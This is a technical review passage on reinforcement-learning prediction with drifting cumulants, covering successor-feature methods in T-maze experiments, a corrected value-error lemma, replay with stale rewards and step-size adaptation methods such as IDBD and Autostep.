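One-step TD's slow chain filters noise. Suppose the cumulant at the goal varies randomly around a fixed mean with variance 25, and a = 0.1. SF-NR passes every fluctuation in w straight to cell 1, where the squared error averages 0.70. One-step TD smooths the signal again at each cell on the way back, which reduces the error in cell 1 to 0.22. SF-NR can match that figure by lowering the step size for w to about 0.032, but then w lags a steadily rising cumulant by 31 passes, compared with 40 for the one-step chain. For a cumulant that is both noisy and drifting, the fair comparison of lags in cell 1 is therefore closer to 31 against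 40 than to 10 against 40. If the cumulant drifts without noise, SF-NR can keep a large step size and its full advantage.

### Four goals in a T-maze

The first experiment uses a small T-shaped grid maze with a short hallway crossing each end of the bar, which makes four dead ends with a goal in each. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and its moves always succeed. McLeod and colleagues gave it four GVFs, one per goal. Each target policy takes the shortest route to its goal, with a discount of 0.9 on the way and 0 on arrival. Each cumulant is zero everywhere except at its own goal.

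Two of the cumulants are constants, drawn at random between −10 and 10 at the start of each run. The other two are the distractor and the drifter, the noisy and drifting signals from the step-size comparison. The distractor is pure noise with mean 1 and variance 25. The drifter starts at 1 and takes a random step with variance 0.01 at every time step, even when the agent doesn't observe it. After 10,000 time steps, its typical distance from its starting value is 10, which is the largest magnitude the constants can have.

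In some runs the agent learned where to go, but its behaviour was fixed for the comparison of prediction methods. It started each episode in a random state, took a random first action, and then walked to the nearest goal, choosing with equal probability in a tie. After the first action, every episode followed one of the four target policies to its end. Over time the agent followed all four equally often, so none of the methods could fail for lack of data about a goal.

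The experiment compared SF-NR with two other methods. One was Tree-Backup, an off-policy form of TD that handles a mismatch between the behaviour and target policies without the probability ratios used on the Critterbot. It updates towards the target policy's average prediction at the next state. At each step, it also multiplies the trace by the discount, λ and the probability that the target policy gives to the action the agent took. The maze's target policies follow the shortest route, so that probability is 0 whenever the agent leaves the route, which ends the trace. SF-NR also used Tree-Backup to learn its successor features, and both methods had λ = 0.9, so the comparison isolates the effect of separating out the cumulant.

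The other method compared was least-squares TD (LSTD). It keeps running averages over all the agent's experience and solves directly for the weights that satisfy the TD equations on average, rather than adjusting them in small steps.

McLeod and colleagues tuned each method on the maze itself. SF-NR and Tree-Backup both used an automatic step-size method called Auto. The researchers searched the same Auto settings for both, and the same ones worked best for both in the grid maze, including an initial step size of 1, so neither had an advantage in tuning. The error measure sums the root mean squared errors of the four GVFs, with state-action pairs weighted by how often the fixed behaviour visits them.

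Averaged over 30 runs, SF-NR had clearly lower error than Tree-Backup, mostly later in learning. McLeod and colleagues also plotted each GVF separately, and SF-NR improved most on the drifting cumulant. Both findings are consistent with the corridor, where learning successor features separately from cumulants should help little until the successor features are accurate, and then help most when a cumulant keeps changing. The results are reported as learning curves with standard errors rather than final figures in a table, so the ranking is much more certain than the size of the gain.

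SF-NR can still improve on Tree-Backup with traces in states beside the other goals. From such a state, the fixed behaviour heads for the nearby goal, so the agent steps towards the drifter only if its random first action points that way. It then turns back, which the drifter's target policy would never do, so the trace ends there. Whatever the value of λ, Tree-Backup therefore passes changes in the drifter through this part of the maze one step at a time, while SF-NR needs only the new weight. The resulting errors are fairly small, because a discount of 0.9 shrinks a change to about a sixth over 17 steps. This slow propagation probably explains part of SF-NR's advantage, but McLeod and colleagues do not break the error down by region, so it is hard to say how much.

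LSTD started well, then stopped improving, and had the highest total error in the grid maze. Like a running average, it gives the first reading of the drifting cumulant as much weight as the latest. If the cumulant's change between visits has variance q, the mean squared gap between its present value and the average of n readings is about nq/3. With 20 time steps between visits, q is 0.2, so after 300 visits the mean squared error is about 20, compared with 0.2 for a learner that copies the latest reading.

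Stale readings can't be the whole explanation, because LSTD was also the worst of the three on the constant cumulants, where old readings are as good as new ones. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the setting with the lowest total error was a poor one for the constant cumulants. LSTD's overall score therefore makes remembering old cumulants look more harmful than it is, and the curve for the drifting cumulant alone is better evidence of the harm.

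The second maze has the same shape but continuous positions. Each move covers 0.08 units, give or take 0.01, in a space one unit across, and the agent receives only its coordinates. Two offset grids of tiles turn these coordinates into features, so that neighbouring positions share weights. The methods ranked as before, with SF-NR tracking better than its rivals and LSTD doing badly on the drifting cumulant. Two coarse grids cannot represent successor features exactly, so successor features evidently don't have to be exact to be useful.

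SF-NR also had an advantage over Tree-Backup in this maze because its reward features identified the four goals. Each goal had its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent arrived there and 0 otherwise. These features specified from the start where cumulants could be non-zero, which Tree-Backup had to learn. McLeod and colleagues say they designed them to avoid a known failure in which reward features produce small false cumulants along the whole path. The grid maze is the fairer test because SF-NR had a separate reward feature for every possible transition there, with no information about which ones mattered.

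SF-NR's advantage over TD learning is speed rather than final accuracy. McLeod and colleagues show that the two methods converge to the same predictions when λ = 1 and the reward features fit the cumulant exactly. If the features don't fit exactly, the predictions differ. When the cumulant is constant and the agent has plenty of time to learn, there is little reason to prefer SF-NR.

Both mazes also satisfy the method's assumptions unusually well. The target policies are fixed, the rules of movement never change, and the drifter has no trend and no reading noise. Fixed transitions are common in this line of work. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly used successor features where only the reward weights changed. No cumulant in the maze combines drift with noise, as the signal from a dirty sensor at a water plant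 would. The method's advantage was smallest for that combination in the corridor calculation. The experiment shows that SF-NR tracks faster when only the cumulant drifts, but how much of the gain would remain on a noisier signal is an open question.

### From reward error to value error

McLeod and colleagues support the experiment with two mathematical results. Lemma 1 concerns an agent with exact successor features and imperfect cumulant weights. If it predicts the immediate reward with some error, how wrong can its long-run predictions be? Let r(s) be the true expected reward in state s under the target policy, r̂(s) the agent's estimate, v(s) the true value, v̂(s) the predicted value and D(s) the weight given to each state, with the weights adding up to 1. According to the lemma,

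sum of D(s) · [v(s) − v̂(s)]² ≤ sum of D(s) · [r(s) − r̂(s)]² / (1 − γ)²

At a discount of 0.9, the right-hand side is 100 times the squared reward error. An error of 0.1 on every step adds up to an error of 1 in the value, which is 100 times larger when squared. This is the worst case. In the corridor, with the four cells weighted equally, an error of 0.1 in the goal's reward produces a squared value error of 0.0075, while the lemma's bound is 0.25.

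The proof writes the value error as a sum. Call the reward error e, and let P stand for averaging over the next state under the target policy. The value error is then

e + γPe + γ²P²e + …

If averaging over next states never increases the weighted size of the error, the whole sum is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times the weighted size of e, and the lemma follows. McLeod and colleagues justify this step by saying that the weights and the transition matrix have eigenvalues of at most 1, but that is not enough. They state the lemma for any weighting that gives every state some weight, and it is false in that generality.

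A world with two states shows why. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads only to itself. The discount is 0.9, and the weights are 0.99 for state 1 and 0.01 for state 2. The agent predicts the reward perfectly in state 1 and is off by 1 in state 2. Its squared reward error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, so the lemma allows a squared value error of at most 1. But an error of 1 on every step in state 2 adds up to an error of 10 there. State 1 is one step away, so its error is 9. The true squared value error is

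0.99 × 81 + 0.01 × 100 = 81.19

The weighting leaves the reward error in a state with very little weight, and the transitions then carry that error into the state with almost all the weight.

The proof does hold when D is the target policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and one step under the policy leaves the stationary shares unchanged, so the weighted squared error cannot grow. In the two-state world, the stationary distribution puts all its weight on state 2. The bound and the true figure are then both 100, but the result does not cover state 1.

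For other weightings, a correct bound has to allow for the mismatch. One way is to start the agent according to the weights D, compute its probability of being in each state after some number of steps, and divide that probability by the state's weight. The square root of the largest such ratio then multiplies every term in the sum after the first. Here the largest ratio is 1/0.01 = 100, so the factor is 10 and the bound on the squared value error is 82.8, just above the true error of 81.19.

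This matters in off-policy learning, where an agent that spends 99% of its time away from a drifting signal can have a small average reward error but large errors in nearly all its values. The fixed behaviour in the T-maze avoids the worst cases by visiting every goal equally often. The flaw is not a reason to go back to plain TD. McLeod and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Kolter that the value error of off-policy TD can be arbitrarily large when the behaviour's state distribution differs severely from the target policy's.

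### A convergence rate for a reward that changes once

Proposition 1 adds a learning rate to the lemma. The agent has exact successor features, the reward function changes, and the agent then collects T transitions. It fits the cumulant weights by recursive least squares, which finds the best fit to all the readings so far after each new one, and it uses the average of the weights it has had along the way. The squared value error is then at most of the order of

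d · log(T) / ((1 − γ)² · T)

with further factors for the size of the rewards and for the mismatch between policies.

McLeod and colleagues compare SF-NR's bound with a published bound for learning values directly, without successor features. The direct-learning bound shrinks no faster than 1/√T, and only as T to the power −1/4 when the updates are noisy. To reduce its bound tenfold, SF-NR needs a little more than ten times as much data, while direct learning needs a hundred times as much in the better case and ten thousand times as much in the noisy one. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one method beats the other on a given problem, but the difference makes sense because predicting an immediate reward is simpler than predicting a long-run sum from one's own estimates.

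The lemma's flaw does not invalidate the proposition, because the proposition's proof measures error with the target policy's weighting. But the agent's data follow the behaviour policy, so the proof multiplies each squared error by a correction ratio. This is valid only if the ratio compares how often the two policies visit each state, which an agent seldom knows in practice. The proof also requires independent transitions, whereas an agent in a maze sees one state after another.

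A larger limitation is that the reward changes once and then stays fixed. Recursive least squares gives every reading since the change equal influence, which is why LSTD failed on the drifter, and averaging the weights over the whole run adds more delay. On a random walk, the estimate's error would grow with the number of readings. The proposition also doesn't cover the version of SF-NR used in the experiment, whose step sizes can stay large.

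The tracking formula for a constant step size applies to the learned reward weight w. With exact successor features and one reward feature, the squared error of a prediction is the squared error of w times ψ², where ψ is the successor feature. If the cumulant drifts for 20 steps between visits and the step size is 1, the squared error of w is 0.2 just before a reading. Ten steps before the last state on the path, ψ is about 0.35, so the squared error of the prediction is about 0.024. This estimate holds as long as the drift continues.

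Neither result accounts for learning the successor features, which SF-NR must do by TD, at TD's slower rate. Errors in these features are also easy to miss. Suppose the agent's estimate for cell 1 has settled at 0.70 instead of 0.729. While the cumulant at the goal is 1, the prediction is off by only 0.03, but if the cumulant drifts up to 10, the error grows to 0.29. The regression can't correct this error because it fits w only to immediate cumulants, and it may already predict all of those perfectly.

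## What replay does when stored rewards go out of date

SF-NR tracks a drifting cumulant quickly only once its successor features are accurate, and it learns those by TD, which is slow. Replay can speed up this learning because the agent trains many times on each transition in its replay buffer. But the cumulants stored there may be out of date.

### Which parts of a stored transition expire

Suppose an agent in the corridor stores a move from cell 4 into the goal with a cumulant of 1, and the reward at the food store later falls to 0.5. As long as the floor stays the same, only the stored cumulant goes out of date. The state, action and next state remain correct even if the agent now behaves differently, because an off-policy learner only needs to know where the action led.

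A TD update from a stored transition moves a prediction toward C + γV(s′). The agent computes V(s′) from its current predictions, so C is the only old number in the target. For moves between cells 1 to 4, C was 0 and still is. Only the C stored for the move into the goal is out of date, but the values of all four cells depend on it.

SF-NR uses C only to fit the cumulant weights w. It can therefore replay its whole history to learn the successor features, while fitting w only to new readings.

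### The error from averaging old readings

An agent that repeatedly replays its last N readings of a cumulant ends up predicting roughly their average. If the cumulant follows a random walk with step variance q, the mean squared error of this average is about qN/3, as it was for LSTD on the drifter. The formula comes from counting the steps the cumulant has taken since each reading.

A reading from k steps ago misses the k random steps since then. The latest step is therefore missing from N − 1 of the N readings, the step before it from N − 2, and so on. The error of the average is a sum of independent steps, multiplied by (N − 1)/N, (N − 2)/N and so on down to 1/N. Its mean square is

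q · [(N − 1)² + (N − 2)² + … + 1²] / N² = q(N − 1)(2N − 1)/(6N) ≈ qN/3

The T-maze's drifting cumulant has q = 0.01, so the squared error is about 0.33 for N = 100 and 33 for N = 10,000. The typical error therefore grows from 0.6 to 5.8. The constant cumulants in that maze lie between −10 and 10, so an error of 5.8 makes the prediction nearly useless.

The error depends on how much time the buffer spans, not on how many readings it contains. If the agent reaches the drifter only once every 20 steps, a buffer of 10,000 transitions holds 500 readings of it, but they still span 10,000 steps, so the squared error is still about 33.

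Old readings do help average out noise. With noise of variance r in each reading, the total squared error is about qN/3 + r/N, which is smallest when N is the square root of 3r/q. For q = 0.01 and r = 25, the best N is 87 and the error is 0.58, only slightly worse than the 0.50 that the best constant step size achieves. A short buffer can therefore track a noisy, drifting cumulant fairly well. But 87 transitions are far too few to learn how a large environment works, so a buffer of this size is poor for learning the successor features.

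### Replay in the continuous T-maze

Early versions of McLeod and colleagues' system used replay and performed surprisingly badly, which they later traced to outdated cumulants and rewards. They then tested replay directly in the continuous T-maze, with the fixed behaviour that visits all four goals. They turned eligibility traces off (λ = 0), searched for the best settings again, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

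Replay helped SF-NR, which used it only for the successor features, but harmed Tree-Backup, which also had to replay old cumulants. LSTD, which also learns from old cumulants, again did poorly. This fits the Tree-Backup result, because a one-step TD learner that replays a fixed set of data until its predictions converge reaches the least-squares solution for that data.

Only one of the four cumulants drifts, so replay should have helped Tree-Backup on the other three predictions. The harm to the prediction of the drifting cumulant was presumably large enough to outweigh that. If the comparison is with the earlier runs at λ = 0.9, part of the harm would come from the loss of traces, which Tree-Backup depends on more than SF-NR does. The experiment also has no version of Tree-Backup that replays old transitions with up-to-date cumulants, which would have shown how much of the harm came from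 the stale ones.

### Tasks that replay protects

In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) found that replay was one of the best remedies for an agent whose circumstances change. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Their method, CLEAR, trains on an equal mix of new and stored experience. An older policy chose the stored actions, so CLEAR uses probability ratios to correct for the difference. It also adds a penalty, called behavioural cloning, when the network's action probabilities or value estimates move away from those it stored when it collected the experience.

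They trained one network on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, and cycled through the tasks in turn. The scores below are average rewards over the whole of training, from three runs of each method:

| Training method | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
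| In turn, CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| In turn, CLEAR with replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| All three at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |

CLEAR closed 75% to 93% of the gap between training on the tasks in turn and training on them all at once. Most of the gain remained without behavioral cloning, so it came mainly from replay. Training on new experience also helped. When the researchers inserted a fourth task into the cycle, ordinary CLEAR learned it equally well whether it appeared early or late, but a version trained only on replay did worse the later the task appeared, because the new task made up a smaller share of the buffer.

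Old rewards did no harm here because the three tasks don't contradict each other. The evidence is in the last row of the table, where a single network trained on all three at once scored at least as well as three separate networks. An old reward for collecting an object is still correct whenever that task returns. In the T-maze, however, the drifter's old and new cumulants are different targets for the same prediction, so no prediction can match both.

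CLEAR would have trouble with the corridor's food store. Suppose every stored arrival at the goal has a reward of 1 and the reward has just dropped to 0.5. With equal numbers of new and stored arrivals, half the updates for cell 4 move the prediction toward 1 and half toward 0.5, so it settles near 0.75. CLEAR's buffer keeps a uniform sample of the entire past, so the old rewards leave slowly. Once the new reward has lasted as long as the old one did, half the stored arrivals still have the old reward and the prediction is about 0.63. The probability ratios can't help because they correct for old action choices, not old rewards. Rolnick and colleagues warn that some changes, such as a change in the available actions, may require an agent to forget selectively.

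Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested replay on a problem in which the rewards contradict each other. Each action adds to the agent's position, so the transitions never change. The reward is a quadratic function of position with a single peak, and the function differs between tasks. The same position can therefore earn a high reward in one task and a low one in the next, and the agent is not told which task it faces.

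3RL combines replay with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of recent states, actions and rewards. When the agent replays an old transition, it also replays the history that came before it, which shows which task the transition belongs to. The agent can then learn the old reward as correct for that task without applying it to the current one. The history serves the same purpose as the clock in the day-and-night example, except that the agent has to infer the task from it.

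Across tens of thousands of runs with randomly chosen settings, 3RL was more robust than plain replay, especially when the space had many dimensions or training was short. Among the best-tuned runs, no method was clearly better than the others. 3RL also did best on a sequence of 10 simulated robot-arm tasks and on a sequence of 20. The researchers sometimes capped stored data at 80% of each batch to keep learning fast.

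3RL can recognise a task because the tasks are limited in number and each has a distinctive pattern of rewards. A cumulant that follows a random walk has no fixed set of past conditions to recognise. The two lines of work also score agents differently. Caccia and colleagues average success over all tasks, including those the agent will never return to, so any forgetting lowers the score. McLeod and colleagues measure error only against the present cumulant, so remembering the drifter's past values does not improve the score. A review, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), makes the general point that the protection replay gives depends on what the stored experience preserves.

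### Choosing which transitions to keep

The simplest remedy for stale data is to keep only recent transitions. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with keeping everything. They changed the motors of a simulated two-legged walker and left the rewards alone, so their experiment concerns the transitions and not the cumulants. It does, however, apply the same change in a permanent and a recurring form. One agent replayed its full history, another replayed only the newest 10,000 transitions, and a third used a buffer designed to keep a varied sample of the past. These are the average returns after the change, over five runs:

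| Change to the walker | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternately weak and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Recent data helped after a permanent change and hurt when the old conditions returned. Yang and colleagues measured how well age identifies stale data by the probability that a randomly chosen stale transition is older than a randomly chosen fresh one. This probability was 1.00 for the permanent changes and 0.54 for the recurring one, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Age is a good guide when a value follows a random walk, because older readings are on average further from the present value, but not when a payment alternates between day and night.

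Even when age is a good guide, discarding every old reading can be wasteful. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the best weight on old data when combining the average of n_o old readings with that of n_f fresh ones. If the true value has moved by M and each reading has noise variance σ², the weight is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

Suppose a reward falls from 1 to 0.5, and the agent has 1,000 old readings and 100 fresh ones. If the noise variance is 1, the best weight on the old average is 4%, so the agent may as well discard it. If the noise variance is 25, the best weight is 48%, and using the old readings cuts the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.13. But to choose the best weight, the agent needs to know the size of the change, which is what it is trying to find out.

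Resizing the replay buffer does not always solve the problem. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) tested a replay-based agent on a simulated four-legged robot while the floor switched between high and low friction every two million steps. The buffers held from one to a million transitions, with 60 runs per size. Some smaller buffers did better than larger ones, but no size let the agent recover from the friction changes as well as an agent that learned from each transition once and stored nothing.

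Another option is to keep transitions of many ages. Kaplanis, Clopath and Shanahan (2020), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Timescale Replay*, designed a buffer for environments that change continuously at an unknown speed. It is a chain of smaller buffers that accumulate experience over different timescales, so the agent has plenty of recent transitions and progressively fewer old ones. *ARROW* (2026) divides the space more simply, with half for the newest data and half for a uniform sample of the past.

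Suppose a buffer covers the last 10,000 steps, and the number of readings it keeps from each age is proportional to 1/age. In the random-walk calculation for the drifter, the average of these readings has a squared error of about 2, compared with 33 for a uniform sample over the same span and 0.33 for the last 100 readings. This mix of ages keeps some very old experience and avoids most of the error from stale readings, but a short buffer still tracks the cumulant better.

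All these buffers choose transitions by age alone, although a change often affects only one place. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a buffer that removes old transitions near the changed part of the environment and keeps the rest. In a grid world with 256 states, an agent with this buffer adapted to a local change and stayed close to the best possible performance, with only about 26,000 stored transitions. Ordinary buffers of every size tested failed. The two largest, with 900,000 and 1.8 million transitions, came close to the best performance at first but then got worse, because newer data from the changed area pushed out data from everywhere else. Local forgetting should suit the T-maze well, since only arrivals at the drifter's goal go out of date. Stored steps through the hallways have a cumulant of zero, which remains correct.

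### Recomputing old rewards

An agent can keep using old transitions if it can work out what rewards they would get today. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) does this for an agent that learns its reward function from people. A teacher picks the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward function that agrees with these choices. Every time the teacher gives more feedback, the reward function changes, and the rewards in the buffer no longer match it. An earlier method avoided this problem by learning only from fresh data, but it needed far more experience.

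PEBBLE instead recalculates the reward of every stored transition whenever it updates the reward function. Lee and colleagues tested this relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with ten runs of each version, and found that it improved performance substantially. A program made the comparisons using the task's true reward, so the teacher's preferences stayed the same and only the agent's model of them changed. If a person's preferences changed, old comparisons would go out of date too, and relabelling the buffer with a model trained on them would not fix that.

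PEBBLE can relabel all its stored rewards because the reward is a function inside the agent. The corridor's food store is outside the agent, so the agent has to visit the goal to learn the current reward. After one visit, it can relabel every stored arrival with the new reward of 0.5. If it then replayed the four moves from cell 4 back to cell 1 with a step size of 1, all four predictions would be right without another walk. Plain TD with relabelled replay can therefore react to a new cumulant as fast as SF-NR, but it has to repeat the replay after each change, whereas SF-NR only has to change w.

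In both cases the agent relies on its estimate of the current cumulant. If the reading of 0.5 was mostly noise, relabelling copies that noise onto every stored arrival. The agent still has to decide how much weight to give a new reading, as it does when it sets the step size for w.

### Letting old predictions fade

Clearing or relabelling the buffer leaves another kind of memory untouched, namely the predictions the agent has already learned for places it no longer visits. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, make these predictions fade. At each step, the agent picks random states, whether or not it has visited them lately, and moves their values a small fraction η of the way towards a baseline b:

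Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · b

With b = 0 and η = 0.01, a value of 0.729 that receives this update at every step falls to 0.27 after 100 steps without a visit. Ordinary learning restores the values of places the agent keeps visiting.

Störck and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of a prediction that fades toward a baseline. Let S be the prediction's error at the last visit plus the most the true value could have moved since then, and let D be the distance between the true value and the baseline. The bound is lowest with complete forgetting if S is greater than D, and with no forgetting if S is smaller. For example, suppose a prediction was exact at 0.729, the baseline is 0, and the true value can move by up to 0.01 per step. If the true value is still near 0.729, forgetting lowers the bound only after about 73 steps. Because the agent rarely knows S or D, Störck and colleagues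 use gradual decay as a compromise.

This analysis is about the worst case, and decay can be a bad choice in the average case. If a cumulant follows a random walk, its last known value is the best available guess, however old, and moving that guess towards zero adds error on average. Decay makes more sense for an agent that has to choose actions, because an old overestimate can keep drawing it to a place where the reward has since fallen.

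The experiments tested agents of this kind in six changing environments. In three, the reward changed, for example by reversing which of two boxes the agent should pick up. Adding decay to a standard replay-based agent improved its average return in all six. Decay also beat periodic network resets in all six, although the differences were small in two of the three environments with changing rewards. PPO, which learns only from fresh data, had the highest return in three of the six and tied for the highest in a fourth, but it failed to learn the box task. Discarding old data entirely is therefore a strong alternative when new experience is easy to collect.

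### Stored returns in a language-model agent

Some agents built on large language models now learn from stored experience without changing the model's weights. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) describes one such method, JitRL. After each attempt at a task, a language model gives every step a reward. JitRL adds up the discounted rewards from each step onwards and stores this return with the state and action. When the agent later meets a similar state, it retrieves the most similar records and averages their returns, both overall and for each action. It then raises the model's scores for actions that did better than average and lowers the others.

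Li and colleagues tested JitRL on WebArena, a set of working websites where an agent follows instructions such as finding customer reviews. The agent tried each task five times, and by the fifth attempt it succeeded on 51% of tasks, compared with 36% for the same model without memory. The experiment cost about $290. Li and colleagues put the cost of a method that retrains the model at about $9,900.

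A stored return goes out of date more easily than a stored transition because it depends on everything that happened afterwards. In the corridor, walking directly from cell 1 gives a return of 0.729. An agent that took one step back on the way would have stored 0.59 for the same first move, even though the corridor and the reward were the same. As the agent improves, its old returns make good actions look worse than they are.

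The proof that JitRL's estimates approach the correct values therefore assumes that the policy changes more and more slowly, so that the agent's current policy is close to the one that produced any record it uses. The proof also treats each stored return as the correct value under the old policy plus random noise, so it does not cover changes in the rewards or the website. If a shop's redesign moved its customer reviews to another menu, JitRL would still retrieve records of the old route, because it selects records by similarity, not age.

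Stored returns are also harder to relabel than stored rewards. If the reward at the goal halves, the return of 0.729 alone isn't enough to work out how much of it came from that reward. JitRL computes a reward for each step before adding them up, so it could keep the separate rewards and recalculate the returns after a change. It would still need a way to detect which rewards had changed.

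## Step sizes that are learned: meta-learning for moving targets

An agent has to decide how far each new reading should move an old estimate, both when it relabels its replay buffer and when it refits a cumulant weight. The best step size depends on the rates of drift and noise, which the agent seldom knows, but its errors give it some evidence. If a prediction is too low ten times in a row, the step size is probably too small, and if the errors alternate between too low and too high, it is probably so large that the prediction is following noise. Step-size adaptation uses these patterns to adjust the step size, usually separately for each weight.

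### IDBD, with three updates by hand

The standard method is Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), which Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, developed for predictions that are weighted sums of inputs. Besides each weight w, the agent stores two more numbers: β, the logarithm of that weight's step size, and h, a memory trace of its recent updates. After each reading the agent computes the error δ, the reading minus the prediction. It then makes these updates for every weight, where x is the weight's input:

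β ← β + θ · δ · x · h

α = e^β

w ← w + α · δ · x

h ← h · [1 − αx²]⁺ + α · δ · x

The constant θ is the *meta step size*, which sets how fast the step sizes change. The raised plus sign means a negative number in the brackets becomes 0. Updating the logarithm, β, keeps every step size positive, and equal changes in β multiply the step size by equal factors.

The trace h estimates how much higher the weight would be now if β had been slightly higher all along. Differentiating the update for w gives the update for h. A higher β makes the current step larger, which contributes αδx. It would also have raised the weight already, leaving less error to correct, which contributes −αx²h. The slope of the squared error with respect to β is −2δxh, so adding a multiple of δxh to β moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error. The derivation ignores how one weight's step size affects the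 other weights, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of weights.

In this example, the corridor's goal has one weight for its reward, and x = 1 on every arrival. The weight and trace start at 0, and the step size starts at 0.1. θ is 0.5, which is large enough to make the changes visible. In the first case, the reward is 1 on every pass, and in the second, it alternates between 1 and −1, starting with 1.

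| | Error δ | Step size α | Weight w | Trace h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, pass 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Steady, pass 2 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| Steady, pass 3 | 0.806 | 0.113 | 0.285 | 0.254 |
| Alternating, pass 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Alternating, pass 2 | −1.100 | 0.095 | −0.004 | −0.014 |
| Alternating, pass 3 | 1.004 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.082 |

The first pass doesn't change the step size because h is still 0. On the second pass of the steady case, β rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, which multiplies the step size by e^0.045 ≈ 1.046. In the alternating case, the second error and h have opposite signs, so β falls by 0.055. By the third pass, the two earlier updates have nearly cancelled in h, so the step size hardly changes. On the fourth pass, the step size falls again, to 0.090.

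The rule also settles at the best constant step size when a target follows a random walk and the agent observes it with independent noise. At that step size, each error is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Since h is built from earlier errors, the product δh averages zero and β has no tendency to rise or fall. Errors are positively correlated when the step size is smaller and negatively correlated when it is larger.

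Sutton also interpreted IDBD as a form of cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out from its training. The agent fits its weights to the readings so far, then uses the next reading as held-out data to test whether larger or smaller steps would have done better. On certain drifting tasks, Sutton found that IDBD performed better than a single step size and arrived at the best step sizes.

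Storing β and h for each weight triples the memory needed for the weights. The Critterbot's 2,160 predictions could share eligibility traces but not h, which depends on each prediction's own errors. The robot's 13 million weights would need 26 million more numbers, a small load for a laptop.

### Units, runaway steps and Autostep

IDBD's weakness is that the best θ depends on the scale of the target. If the corridor's owner starts recording the payment in cents instead of dollars, δ and h both become 100 times larger, and the same θ changes β by 10,000 times as much. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task whose correct weights were ±0.1, ±1 or ±10. The best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude across the three versions, while the best step size for ordinary gradient descent stayed the same. (Exact scaling predicts four orders,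 so the fifth probably comes from the spacing of the values they tried.) A water-treatment plant whose 185 sensors report in different units would need a different θ for almost every sensor.

The other danger is that step sizes grow out of control. A long series of errors with the same sign makes h large, which raises β, and the step size grows exponentially with β. Sutton suggested limiting each change in β to 2 in either direction and capping the step sizes, as Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2019) recount in *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning*. Even with the first limit, a step size can grow by a factor of 7.4 in one update. Users also have to choose both thresholds for each problem, so IDBD "does not fully escape" tuning, as Kearney and colleagues put it.

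Autostep, which Mahmood, Sutton and colleagues published in 2012, addresses both problems. It divides δxh by a running estimate of that product's size, so changing from dollars to cents makes no difference. Each update removes a fraction of the current error equal to the sum of αx² over all the inputs. If that sum exceeds 1, the prediction would overshoot the reading, so Autostep scales the step sizes down. With the Critterbot's 457 active features, a step size of 0.1 on each would make that sum almost 46.

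AdaGain (Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) uses a different objective. According to Degris and colleagues, it tunes the step sizes to make the base learner's gradients small, whatever that learner minimises. AdaGain can therefore work on top of another optimiser, and combined with RMSProp it could outperform other methods in a continual-learning setting. It is also more complex, because McLeod and colleagues say it requires finite differencing, which estimates a derivative by comparing results at two nearby points. They preferred Auto, the variant of Autostep they used in the T-maze, and found that it worked nearly as well.

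### Step sizes for TD learning

IDBD needs to observe the right answer after each prediction. A TD learner sees only a cumulant and its own next prediction, and it may also keep an eligibility trace z. Kearney and colleagues extended the method to this setting under the name TIDBD. The error δ becomes the TD error, and the updates become

β ← β + θ · δ · x · h

w ← w + α · δ · z

h ← h · [1 − αxz]⁺ + α · δ · z

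This version treats the target as a constant when differentiating, as ordinary TD learning does. Kearney and colleagues also derived a version that differentiates through the next prediction. They report that their methods learned to distinguish relevant from irrelevant features in a grid world and in a prediction task on a real robot. They treat a step size as a measure of relevance, which makes sense for inputs that only add noise. But an input whose weight is large, well learned and constant also needs only a small step size, so a small step size doesn't prove that an input is useless.

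Thill had independently proposed a different update for β in 2015, using z in place of x. *Step-size Adaptation for TD(λ)* (Javed, 2021) compares the two updates. Suppose the corridor agent reaches the goal and finds an unexpected reward. With λ = 0.9, z is 1 for cell 4, 0.81 for cell 3, 0.66 for cell 2 and 0.53 for cell 1. Both methods correct all four predictions, but TIDBD adjusts only cell 4's step size, while Thill's rule can adjust all four.

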